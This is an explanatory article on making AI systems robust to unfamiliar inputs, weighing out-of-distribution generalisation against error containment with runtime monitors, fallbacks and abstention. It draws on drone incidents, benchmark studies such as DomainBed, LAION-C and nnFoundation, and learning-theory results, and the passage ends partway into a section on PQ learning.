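# Out-of-distribution generalisation and error containment as routes to AI robustness

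## What are the two routes, and how do they differ?

Out-of-distribution generalisation and error containment are two ways of keeping an AI system safe when its inputs are unlike its training data. A machine-learning model learns a pattern from examples, and its developers usually test it on more examples from the same source. In use, it will also receive other inputs, such as pictures of weather that the training pictures never showed or records of a disease that none of the training patients had. Such inputs are *out-of-distribution* (OOD), while those that resemble the training data are *in-distribution*. *OOD generalisation* means giving right answers, or taking right actions, on OOD inputs. *Error containment* is any measure that limits the harm of a model's errors without making the model itself more accurate.

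*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses a delivery drone as a running example. Suppose such a drone has a vision model that marks obstacles in each camera image, and planning software that steers round whatever the model marks. The boom of a construction crane blocks the drone's route, and no training image contained a crane. If the vision model doesn't mark the boom, the planner treats that space as empty.

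An engineer who takes the generalisation route tries to get the model to mark the boom anyway. They could collect more varied pictures, alter the existing ones (different light, added blur) or start from a larger model with broader pretraining. If it works, the drone flies round the crane and delivers the parcel.

Containment leaves the vision model as it is. The engineer adds a *runtime monitor*, a component that watches the system in use and signals when its output should not be trusted. The drone then switches to a *fallback*, a behaviour that replaces the normal one, such as slowing down, turning back or landing. A drone sitting in an empty yard has reached a *safe state*, a condition it can hold without causing harm. The operator can also narrow the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions (places, weather, times, tasks) in which the system may operate, and keep drones grounded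 until somebody has checked the route. If containment works, the parcel arrives late or not at all, but the drone causes no damage.

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona. According to the preliminary federal findings in Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, the crew had put the crane up between 7:30 and 8:00 that morning. The first drone struck it at 9:49, and the second arrived while the operator was still looking into the first impact. No failure of vision has been proven. AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon's internal review found no fault in the drones or their technology, and that the company said it would change its procedures for moving obstacles. That change is containment, because it leaves the software's accuracy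 unchanged.

### What can shift

The training distribution p_train(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of input *x* and correct answer *y* in the process that produced the training examples. The test distribution p_test(x, y) gives the same probability for pairs encountered in use. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the two. Since p(x, y) equals both p(x)·p(y | x) and p(y)·p(x | y), a shift can be described by which factor has changed.

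In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right answer for each input, given by p(y | x), stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then flies at night. The correct label for a power line is the same in the dark. In *label shift*, the frequency of each label, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y), stays the same. This happens when a company deploys a pedestrian detector in a country with more pedestrians on the streets. Each pedestrian looks as before, but the detector may require too much evidence to report one because pedestrians were less common in its training data.

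*Concept shift* changes the relation between inputs and correct answers. As a drone's actuators wear out, the same motor command produces a different movement, so a learned model of the drone's dynamics becomes inaccurate even though the commands look normal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the correct answers can change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, so familiar-looking inputs don't guarantee that a model's outputs are still correct.

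With an *unseen class*, the right answer is missing from the model's list of possible outputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a picture of a frog shown to a classifier that sorts cats from dogs. Better generalisation can't help that classifier, because both of its possible answers are wrong. It can avoid the error only by *abstention*, which means declining to answer or act on an input. Whether the crane belongs to an unseen class depends on the model's possible outputs. It is an odd-looking member of a known class for a vision model that marks "obstacle", but a new class for one that can only choose between tree, building and bird.

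Engineers seldom learn in time which of these shifts is happening. Methods that assume covariate shift require p(y | x) to stay the same, and checking this requires correct labels for data from the new conditions. Such labels are scarce or absent during deployment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls the assumption untestable and treats this as a safety problem in itself, because a system that relies on the assumption can fail without any sign.

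### Has the population shifted, or is this model out of its depth?

All four definitions describe populations of inputs. A drone about to fly past a crane has a narrower problem, which is whether its model can handle the current image. Sinha and colleagues call uncertainty about this *functional uncertainty* and distinguish it from distribution shift, since a model can do badly on a rare input even when training and test distributions are identical.

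Guérin and colleagues make the distinction exact by defining the *scope* of a model f as the set of inputs it answers correctly, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the correct answer. Scope depends on the model, so it changes when a different network is trained on the same data, even though the training distribution does not. An input outside the distribution can still be in scope, which means the model has generalised to it. Ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs are inside the distribution but out of scope.

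Their brightness test shows that an input's unfamiliarity is a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong. An image classifier scored 93.7% on the original test pictures of a standard ten-class set, 80.4% with the brightness factor at two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. Any cutoff for calling these pictures out-of-distribution is a choice, and a monitor that rejected everything at factor two would discard about four right answers for each wrong one.

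The errors on familiar inputs are the more dangerous gap. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which was possible because they knew the origin of every image in their test sets. They tested it on 27 combinations of familiar images with foreign or altered ones, using two network designs. Even with unseen classes, the most favourable case, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, and it did worse under covariate shift and deliberate attack. These were small benchmark images, and the figure depends on the mix of inputs. If a system meets mostly familiar inputs, a larger share of its errors will be on those inputs, and a perfect OOD detector will miss them.

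Aviation researchers now separate three checks. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built all three for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first tests whether the aircraft's position and attitude fall within the operational design domain. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation and similar properties with those of the training images. The third compares the network's internal values with those it produced when it was right. In practice these boundaries differ even before training. Only about 64% of the training images in the public dataset they used (7,868 of 12,212) lay inside the operational design domain they had defined, and they discarded the rest.

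### From unfamiliar input to harm

An unfamiliar input can lead to harm in several steps. The model makes an error on the input, the system acts on the error, and the action does harm. No step is certain to follow from the one before, and out-of-distribution generalisation and error containment act at different points in the sequence.

| Point in the chain | Route that acts there | On the drone |
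|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar input arrives | Containment | Fly only by day, on routes that somebody has checked |
| The input leads to a model error | Generalisation | Train on night images and a wider range of obstacles |
| The error leads to an action | Containment | Slow down or land when the monitor signals |
| The action leads to harm | Containment | Cap the speed and weight, keep away from crowds |

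Generalisation has only one row, but it is the row in which the parcel is delivered. Containment makes the system safer but reduces the service it provides. One measure of this loss is *coverage*, the share of inputs that a system answers when it is allowed to abstain. Part of the loss comes from *false alarms*, which are signals on inputs that the model would have handled correctly.

On the other hand, the measures in the last two rows do not depend on how the error arose. A speed limit makes a crash less severe whether the model missed a crane or an ordinary tree, while more night images may not help prevent a mistake in daylight.

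The same model error can also matter a great deal or hardly at all. Sinha and colleagues compare a drone's vision model missing a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed with it missing a nearby tree. A monitor that checks only the vision model would count both as misses. The system has to judge the drone's next action, which requires information from the rest of the drone, such as speed, heading and other sensors.

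Abstention also works differently for robots. A program that reads addresses can leave an envelope for a clerk, which is *deferral*, passing the decision to a human or another system. A drone at thirty metres cannot do nothing, because hovering and landing are both actions with risks, so abstaining helps a robot only if it has a good fallback action.

Sometimes error containment is the only route left. In November 2026 an Amazon drone delivered a parcel to a back garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan, then hit a fibre-optic cable as it took off and lost a propeller, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. It fell on the neighbour's garage and damaged some shingles, but nobody was hurt. The US aviation regulator is investigating and has not announced a cause. Whatever the cause, better vision could have done little once the propeller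 was gone. Amazon makes nearly 6,000 drone flights a day, according to the same report, so something that happens once in a million flights would happen about twice a year.

### Where the distinction came from

The containment side is older than modern machine learning. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters spoiled by worn type and electrical noise. Chow assigned weights to the consequences of each recognition decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Another version of the problem fixes the share of characters that the machine may reject and minimises the errors among the rest. The solution, now known as Chow's rule, is to reject a character whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold.

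That works for a smudge that could be a 3 or an 8. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call this *ambiguity rejection* and distinguish it from *novelty rejection*, which is for inputs too far from anything in the training data. Containment will always be needed for some ambiguous inputs, because more training data does not help when the input lacks the information that determines the answer. Novelty needs a different test from Chow's because, as Varshney (2016) explains in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, a classifier can be confident about an input that resembles nothing in its training data. Classifiers are usually least confident near the boundary between two classes, which is sensible where training examples are dense. Where there are none, the boundary's position comes from the model's built-in assumptions, so an input's distance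 from it means little. For rare combinations of features, Varshney would send every case to a person.

Varshney's paper also covered both routes, using terms from general safety engineering. *Inherently safe design* removes the hazard, as when airship builders leave out hydrogen. In machine learning, this means using a model that people can interpret, or leaving out features that only happen to correlate with the outcome in the training data. *Safety reserves* leave a margin for unknown conditions by limiting the worst-case loss. Both aim at better answers under shift. *Safe fail* covers fuses, the dead man's switch on a train and, for a classifier, the reject option. *Procedural safeguards*, such as audits and operator training, sit outside the model. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the scheme to self-driving cars, judged inherently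 safe AI to be far off, and concentrated on safe failure and margins.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in the same year as Varshney's paper, combines both routes in one goal. A model should often perform well on a new distribution, and there should be a reliable sign when it performs badly, so that the system can act cautiously or ask a human. In the paper's example, speech recognition models trained on clean recordings did very poorly on noisy ones, yet were often highly confident. The paper also notes that containment may be possible where generalisation is not, because even when data are too unfamiliar for a model to find the right answer, it may be possible to estimate that the error rate is high, which is enough to justify caution.

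Much of the earlier work scored a model on separate test images. In 2022, Sinha and colleagues considered the whole system, asking what happens to a robot that uses the model repeatedly, and sorted the problems by timescale. In *real time*, the concern is a single input and the decision that depends on it. Over an *episode*, such as one flight, errors come in runs, because a drone that sets out at night gets dark images the whole way. It may survive one error but not ten in a row. The drone also has some control over its inputs and can avoid sharp manoeuvres where it has little data. Over the *data lifecycle*, engineers retrain the model on what the fleet has recorded. A small drone cannot store everything, and saving data only after a crash would yield very little, since crashes have to be extremely rare even when individual components err often.

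### Where the line blurs

A monitor that limits harm from errors can also improve generalisation by flagging inputs for retraining. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) describe this cycle in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, for systems that predict how cars and people will move. While in use, the system detects a shift in its inputs and falls back if necessary. Engineers then label a selection of the flagged inputs, and the next model learns from them.

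Containment is harder when the fallback is itself a learned model. Suppose the drone's monitor signals trouble at night and the drone has to land. If a second vision model with the same camera and the same daytime training has to find clear ground, it may fail on the same images as the first. Sinha and colleagues warn of a drone that responds to poor sensing by landing on a busy road. The monitor may have the same weakness, since the ones that Guérin and colleagues tested were all fitted to the training data of the network they monitored. The fallback and monitor serve to contain the main model's errors, but they still have to generalise. Their task may be easier, since finding an empty patch of grass is simpler than flying across a city.

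One solution is to build the check without machine learning. The operational-design-domain monitor of Dario and colleagues applies fixed rules to the aircraft's position and attitude, which in service would come from separate sensors. Engineers can verify and certify such rules, but the rules cover only conditions that someone has specified and an instrument measures. When the researchers added fog and blur to the runway images, the recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the change.

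## How far can training prepare a model for unfamiliar inputs?

Mathematicians have proved that no method does well under every possible shift from the training data, so training can prepare a model for new inputs only by relying on an assumption about how they will relate to the old ones. The available methods differ mainly in that assumption. Most engineers start with a method that assumes no shift.

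Ordinary training is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Given n training examples (x_i, y_i) and a loss function ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is, it means searching for the model f with the lowest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i). With enough examples, a low average loss in training is good evidence of a low average loss in use, provided the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the examples.

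Good average performance in training is no longer evidence that a model will do well once the inputs shift, partly because the model was trained for that average. Suppose that 95% of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A model that looks only at the ground is right 95% of the time. The animal's shape is a better guide, but in training it gives a better answer than the ground for only 5% of the photographs. A link that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere, like the one between cows and grass, is called a *spurious correlation*.

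Models can rely on spurious features, such as the background in a photo of an animal, even on easy tasks where one would expect training to find the right feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed this in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Their proofs concern simple linear classifiers, for which they identified two separate ways that a spurious correlation can skew the training data and mislead the model. They then designed experiments to isolate each one in modern neural networks.

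### Building in a guess about the shift

The simplest remedy is *data augmentation*, in which the engineer adds altered copies of the training images (cropped, mirrored, recoloured) and keeps their labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as removing features. If the same cow appears in green, grey and orange light and the label is always "cow", colour no longer helps the model predict the label. Augmentation improves out-of-distribution accuracy if the engineer varies the property that later shifts. For example, someone who knows that a drone will fly at night can darken its training images. Engineers can't plan augmentations for shifts they haven't foreseen, however, and training a model to ignore a property may also make that property harder for a monitor to notice.

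*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises a model's loss on the worst-performing group of training data, instead of its average loss over all the data. The engineer divides the data into groups, such as day flights and night flights, and trains the model f to minimise max_g R_g(f), where R_g(f) is the average loss on group g. In practice, training gives more weight to the groups with higher loss.

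Suppose that 95% of a drone's training images show daylight and the rest show night. Model A errs on 1% of the day images and 21% of the night images, and model B on 3% and 5%. ERM selects A, because its overall error rate is 2.0% against B's 3.1%. Group DRO selects B, because its error rate on its worst group is 5% against A's 21%. If the drone later flies mostly at night, B is a much better choice. No new mixture of day and night can push B's average error above the 5% of its worst group. But this guarantee covers only new mixtures of the training groups, so it does not extend to fog if none of those groups contained fog.

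*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) tries to prepare a model for conditions that were in none of the groups. It splits the model f = w∘φ into φ, which turns an image into a list of features, and w, a simple linear classifier that turns the features into an answer. Training looks for features for which the same w is the best classifier in every training *domain*, meaning every separate source of data, such as a country or a hospital. If grass goes with cows 95% of the time in one country's photographs and 70% in another's, the best weight to put on grass differs between the two countries, so IRM should drop grass and keep shape. IRM assumes that whatever held across all the training domains will hold in the next one. If cows stand on grass equally often in every training domain, IRM has no basis for keeping shape over grass.

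Other methods try to make a model's features similar across domains. CORAL, for example, matches their mean and covariance. This suits domains that differ in camera or lighting, but it could erase a difference that matters, such as one hospital having sicker patients.

Many of these methods add a penalty to the ordinary training loss and minimise the two together. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) gives one reason this can backfire. The error in a new domain is at most the training error plus the gap between the training and new domains, and the penalty is meant to shrink that gap. But unless the same changes to the model happen to lower both the penalty and the training loss, lowering one raises the other, and the model can perform worse on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The paper instead proposes minimising the penalty only among models whose training loss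 has already settled. Its results supported the suspicion that existing methods sacrifice too much training accuracy.

### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of such methods. Each seemed to beat ERM, but the results came from different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common testbed of seven image collections, to compare the methods. Each collection is divided into domains, such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object in one collection, and digits rotated by various angles in another. For each collection, they trained networks on all but one domain and tested them on the one left out. They ran nine methods, including ERM, with twenty random choices of settings each, then repeated the whole study three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks.

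CORAL had the highest average accuracy on the hidden domains, at 67.2%, compared with 67.0% for ERM, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group DRO. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point, whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. Their ERM also outscored the best published results they had found for four of the collections, so the specialised methods had previously been compared with a weak version of the baseline. They attributed their ERM's results to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and noted that the other methods might also gain from these changes.

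This result only compared ERM with other methods. ERM's own scores were not good, and on two of the seven collections it classified fewer than half of the images correctly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked whether any method could do much better than ERM, and whether anyone should expect a network to recognise cartoons after seeing only photographs. They noted that someone who needed to classify cartoons would collect and label a few.

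Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared invariant risk minimisation (IRM) with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label. When they chose the settings using data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, hardly better than guessing between the two possible labels. When they used data from the hidden domain to choose, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM can therefore do what its designers intended if it has the right settings, but finding them took data from the conditions that were supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They also stressed that every method, including ERM, depends on an assumption nobody can test in advance.

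### Accuracy on the line, and where it breaks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had asked for more realistic tasks, such as medical images from different hospitals. In 2021, a suite of datasets called WILDS supplied some, with shifts drawn from real uses, including tissue slides from a new hospital, animal photographs from a new camera and satellite images from later years. Models trained in the ordinary way were much less accurate on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, and the specialised training methods of the time did not close the gap.

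In the same year researchers described a pattern that made this look less worrying. Plot many models as points, with accuracy on familiar data along one axis and accuracy on unfamiliar data along the other, and on many benchmarks the points fall close to a straight line. They called it *accuracy on the line*. If it held generally, an engineer could forget about special methods, improve ordinary accuracy and expect the rest to follow. It would also mean that spurious correlations are rare in practice, because a model that leaned on one would gain on familiar data and lose on unfamiliar data, and so fall off the line. (The pattern concerns the ranking of models. All of them may lose twenty points under the shift and still lie on a line.)

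Later research has found several reasons the line can be misleading, including the choice of benchmark. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports on work by Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo, who call a benchmark *misspecified* if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the test. Such a benchmark can't be used to test whether a model resists harmful correlations, because it contains none. They showed that accuracy on the line doesn't occur in benchmarks that do test for this, but found it in many of the image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS.

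If most of DomainBed's datasets contain little that could mislead ERM, it isn't surprising that ERM was hard to beat on them. Coloured MNIST does have a misleading clue built in, and IRM had its clearest win there, though only with the help of the hidden domain.

Stanford HAI gives the example of a model trained to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis, so a model can score well by finding tubes. It then fails on patients without a tube, including those doctors have not yet diagnosed. A test set from a second hospital may not reveal the problem, since doctors there insert chest tubes too.

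Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too, but wrong training labels can reverse this pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments on coloured digits in which the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the training labels. The usual pattern held when they corrupted few labels, but when they corrupted many, the models that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. The same reversal occurred with satellite images, where stopping training before the network had fitted every example, including the mislabelled ones, restored the usual pattern. Stopping early is easy, but a team will only think of it if it suspects that some labels are wrong.

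Averaging can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data is often an artefact of combining many kinds of unfamiliar example into one score. Their method, OODSelect, searches the unfamiliar test set for subsets where the correlation fails. According to the MIT IMES article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the search uses thousands of trained models to find examples that the models most accurate on familiar data get wrong. Because such a search could simply collect the hardest pictures, the researchers separated out examples that are difficult to classify, and the subsets they found were coherent groups.

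In one case reported in the MIT LIDS version of the article, chest X-ray models that had improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity. A hospital that chose the model with the best average performance would have made things worse for those patients, and could not have seen this from the average.

### Does scale improve generalisation, or make fewer inputs unfamiliar?

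Since 2021 most of the progress has come from *pretraining*, in which a developer trains a large network on a huge and varied collection of data, often unlabelled. The developer then adjusts the network to the task with a smaller labelled set, which is called *fine-tuning*. The assumption is that the collection contains, or nearly contains, the inputs the model will later receive. Pretraining has worked very well on the usual benchmarks, though researchers disagree about why.

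Much of the disagreement goes back to ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of robustness to corrupted images. It consists of pictures from ImageNet, a curated collection of labelled photographs, with added blur, noise, weather effects and compression damage. These corruptions were new to networks trained on clean ImageNet pictures. Newer models train on collections such as LAION-400M, some 400 million captioned pictures from the web, where blurred and badly compressed photographs are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that the model was trained on similar corruptions. They cite research that found the same kind of overlap for benchmarks built on changes of style, and an earlier finding that augmentations designed to improve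 ImageNet-C scores worked because they resembled the ImageNet-C corruptions.

To test models on unfamiliar distortions, Li and colleagues built LAION-C, a dataset with six distortions that hardly occur on the web. One replaces each tile of an image with a small picture of matching colour, another rebuilds the image from bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers cut from other images. The task is to sort the pictures into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair. Each distortion comes in five strengths, set so that at the top strength either people or a standard vision model could only guess. LAION-C is about 70 from LAION on a common measure of the distance between image collections, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

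One study tested 58 models and 19 people on distorted images, giving each person two and a half seconds to look at each image. On the mosaic, vertical-line and "glitched" images, the best models and the best people did about equally well, except that people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. On images with stickers, geometric shapes or a checkerboard of uneven brightness, the best model did far better than the best person. A few years earlier, people had done much better than models in tests of this kind.

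Li and colleagues take this as evidence of real progress in handling the unexpected, and it is the best evidence for that view. But they picked the best model separately for each distortion, whereas a deployed system usually has to rely on one model for everything, and people still beat most of the models on mosaics and glitched images. The models also made different mistakes from people. On a scale where 1 means errors on exactly the same images and 0 means no more overlap than chance, the overlap between models and people was between 0 and 0.4. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use cues such as background pixels, which help on this test but might not help elsewhere.

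Another experiment in the paper gives more support to the opposing view. Li and colleagues tested a very large model, pretrained on about two billion web pictures, before and after fine-tuning on images with the same six distortions. The model classified 99.8% of the undistorted images correctly.

| Distortion | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
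| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Brightness checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The gains show that the distorted pictures still held enough information to classify most of them. The model had not learned to use this information from two billion ordinary pictures, although they had given it some ability to cope with new distortions. It did far better after training on about 336,000 distorted pictures.

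For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model generalises to unfamiliar inputs or has trained on similar ones. If the training data includes construction cranes, a delivery drone will avoid them, and its operator needn't care whether that counts as generalisation. The difference matters when someone uses a benchmark score to predict how the model will handle things missing from its training data. If the benchmark resembles the training data, the prediction will be too optimistic, and the overlap is hard to check in a collection of billions of pictures.

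### A hospital the model has not seen

Medicine offers a more practical test, because moving to a new hospital changes the scanners, procedures and patients all at once. In *nnFoundation*, Ulrich Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained networks on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources. They pretrained the network discussed here by hiding three quarters of each scan and having it fill in the missing parts, which needs no labels. They then fine-tuned it to outline organs and tumours on labelled scans from some places and tested it on scans from others. As a control, they trained the same network on the same labelled scans without pretraining.

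The score is the Dice coefficient, which compares the region A the model outlines with the region B the reference labels mark. It equals 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|), so 1 means perfect overlap and 0 means none. It measures how well an outline fits, so a score of 0.83 doesn't mean the model was right about 83% of patients.

| Task and shift | Pretrained: familiar → unfamiliar | Not pretrained: familiar → unfamiliar |
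|---|---|---|
| Heart MRI, new centre | 0.882 → 0.833 | 0.876 → 0.796 |
| Heart MRI, different dataset | 0.882 → 0.825 | 0.876 → 0.803 |
| Pancreas MRI, new centres | 0.821 → 0.793 | 0.822 → 0.783 |
| Vertebrae CT, different dataset | 0.918 → 0.772 | 0.862 → 0.660 |
| Mean over all seven shifts tested | 0.849 → 0.749 | 0.824 → 0.704 |

For the heart scans at a new centre, pretraining raised the score by only 0.006 on familiar data but by 0.037 on unfamiliar data. Tests at the original hospitals alone would have made pretraining look barely useful. Across the seven shifts, it raised the score on unfamiliar data by 0.045, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.021 to 0.074, which excludes zero.

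It is less clear whether pretraining made the network less sensitive to the shift or just better everywhere. The pretrained network kept 88.2% of its score on familiar data and the other network kept 85.4%, but the interval for this difference runs from slightly below zero to 5.6 percentage points. The benefit was also uneven: it was small on the pancreas, and in a seventh setting, bladder cancer, even the pretrained network's score fell from 0.737 to 0.532 at new centres.

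These results can't settle the dispute about scale. Ulrich Harsy and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the gains come from the number of scans, their variety, the mix of scan types or the care taken in selecting them. They removed scans that duplicated their test data, but the pretraining collection has 125 sources and may well contain scans from machines like those at the "new" hospitals. If so, those hospitals were new only relative to the fine-tuning data. More parameters brought no consistent benefit for this type of network, and the final version is the smaller of the two they tried, with 102 million parameters.

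A comparison with Merlin, an earlier model, shows how easily results on one dataset can mislead. Merlin's developers had pretrained it on about 15,000 CT scans and no MRI. It scored 0.827 on heart MRI from the new centre, close to the score of the network trained on 2.1 million scans. But its mean score over all seven shifts was 0.705, nearly the same as that of the network with no pretraining.

### New objects and rooms for robots

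Robots still need to improve a lot at handling unfamiliar inputs. A robot that meets an unfamiliar object has to recognise it and move correctly, and every movement changes what it sees next. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into arm movements. The team pretrained it on more than 37,000 hours of recorded movement from 16 kinds of robot body, together with about 270 million pairs of images and text.

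Without further training, the model could carry out some instructions involving unfamiliar objects or settings. One robot handled a pepper that was absent from its training data, with containers that had never appeared together. Another picked out grapes, also absent from that robot's data, in a room it had not seen. These are selected demonstrations, and the success rates on longer tasks are less encouraging.

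| Robot | Mean success, familiar tasks | Mean success, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AgileX PiPER | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Maker H01 | 58.3% | 13.3% |

Each mean covers three tasks, and on the PiPER one of the unfamiliar tasks never succeeded. The two columns contain partly different tasks, and the unfamiliar ones, such as wrapping a gift, may be harder in any case, so the drop does not measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone. The developers also ran these tests themselves. Even so, if a robot fails at roughly three quarters or more of its unfamiliar tasks, its robustness will depend heavily on what happens after a failure.

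Ye and colleagues found that the model did better when the movement stayed much the same and only the object or its position changed. It did worse when the object, scene and task all changed together, as usually happens when a robot moves to a new home.

More data helped. Success at handling fruit rose fairly smoothly with the amount of robot data, while success at folding crumpled clothes depended on it much more sharply. The developers also added recordings of people doing tasks by hand to 3,000 hours of robot data. Two kinds of human recording each improved the results, and combining them worked best, which suggests that variety matters as well as volume. Larger models did not always perform better. Among three versions that the team compared, the one with 8.5 billion parameters never managed to fold a shirt, while the one with 3.5 billion succeeded 30% of the time. The three versions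 differed in more than size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

### Learning after deployment

The methods so far all finish before the model receives its first unfamiliar input, but a model can also keep adapting while in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do this. A language model can receive worked examples of the new task along with the question, or look up relevant documents before answering. Neither method changes the model itself. Developers can also fine-tune the model on new knowledge or edit particular facts stored in it.

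*Test-time training* goes further and changes the network's weights in response to inputs as they arrive. The correct answers for these inputs are not available, so the network needs a second task whose answers come from the inputs themselves, such as filling in a hidden part of an image. The system adjusts the network until it fills in the new images better, then uses the adjusted network for the original task. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, after finding little difference in performance between methods fixed in advance, named adaptation during use as a promising direction.

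The assumption is that an update which improves the second task also improves the real one. This is plausible under covariate shift, when only the look of the images changes. When night falls, a drone gets hundreds of dark images in a row, which the network can use to adapt. But the boom of a crane may appear in only a few frames before the drone has to turn, and those may be too few for the network to adapt.

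Concept shift is harder, because the right answers may change while the inputs look the same. It is easier to handle when the correct answer can be observed soon after the model acts. For example, a drone with worn actuators can give a motor command, measure how it moved, and correct its model of its own dynamics a moment later. A radiology model gets no comparable feedback when it outlines the wrong region.

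Adaptation also makes a system harder to check. The network in use is no longer the one the engineers tested, and if its early answers in the new conditions are wrong, an update that relies on them can reinforce the mistake. Some monitors also need stored values that go out of date as soon as the weights change, such as the runway check that Dario and colleagues based on the network's internal values.

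## What can be proved about answering everywhere and about abstaining?

Better training cannot help with an input if the training data don't determine the right answer. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on worktops that held only mugs and ingredients, and then encounters a vase in its way. Breaking the vase could be bad, harmless or welcome, and all three possibilities fit the training data equally well, because no training run contained a vase. More runs on the same worktops would not show which is true. Pretraining on other data might help, since most people don't want their vases broken, but the robot would then be assuming that its owner is like most people. The developers can add vases to the training runs, but the same problem will return with the next object they did not think of.

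Learning theorists have formalised this argument by asking what a learner can guarantee if the truth may be any rule that fits its data. The learner can guarantee very little if it must always answer, but much more if it may abstain. The stronger guarantees require assumptions that many deployed systems do not meet.

### Why a model that must always answer has no guarantee

Let P be the distribution of training inputs, Q the distribution of test inputs, and f the rule that gives the correct answer, yes or no, to each input. This is covariate shift, because f is the same under P and Q. Suppose that P and Q have no inputs in common. Then for any test input, two rules can agree with every training example but give different answers to that input. If a fair coin decided the correct answer to each test input, any classifier would be wrong half the time on average, whatever it had learned from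 P. So for any classifier, there is at least one rule consistent with the training examples under which its error rate on Q is 50% or more. Seeing the test inputs without their answers doesn't help, because the inputs don't depend on the coin tosses.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied a less extreme case, in which the learner has labelled training data and unlabelled test data. They considered three assumptions: the two input distributions are similar, some available classifier does well on both, and the shift is a covariate shift. They proved that if either of the first two fails, the remaining assumptions cannot guarantee success. Covariate shift, the assumption engineers most often make, is therefore not enough on its own.

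A popular remedy for a mismatch between training and test inputs is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. For some pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, this reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them cheaper, but the learner may still need far too many.

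If no input is more than M times as common in use as it was in training, a classifier's error rate in use is guaranteed to be at most M times its error rate in training conditions. For example, if the error rate in training conditions is 1% and M is 5, the error rate in use is at most 5%. But no such M exists for a drone that was trained without cranes and then encounters one, because images of cranes had probability zero in training.

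### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee in *Beyond Perturbations* that holds for every P and Q. Their learner may abstain on an input, which this literature calls *rejecting* it, and it receives unlabelled test inputs before choosing which to reject. They named the model *PQ learning* after the two distributions.

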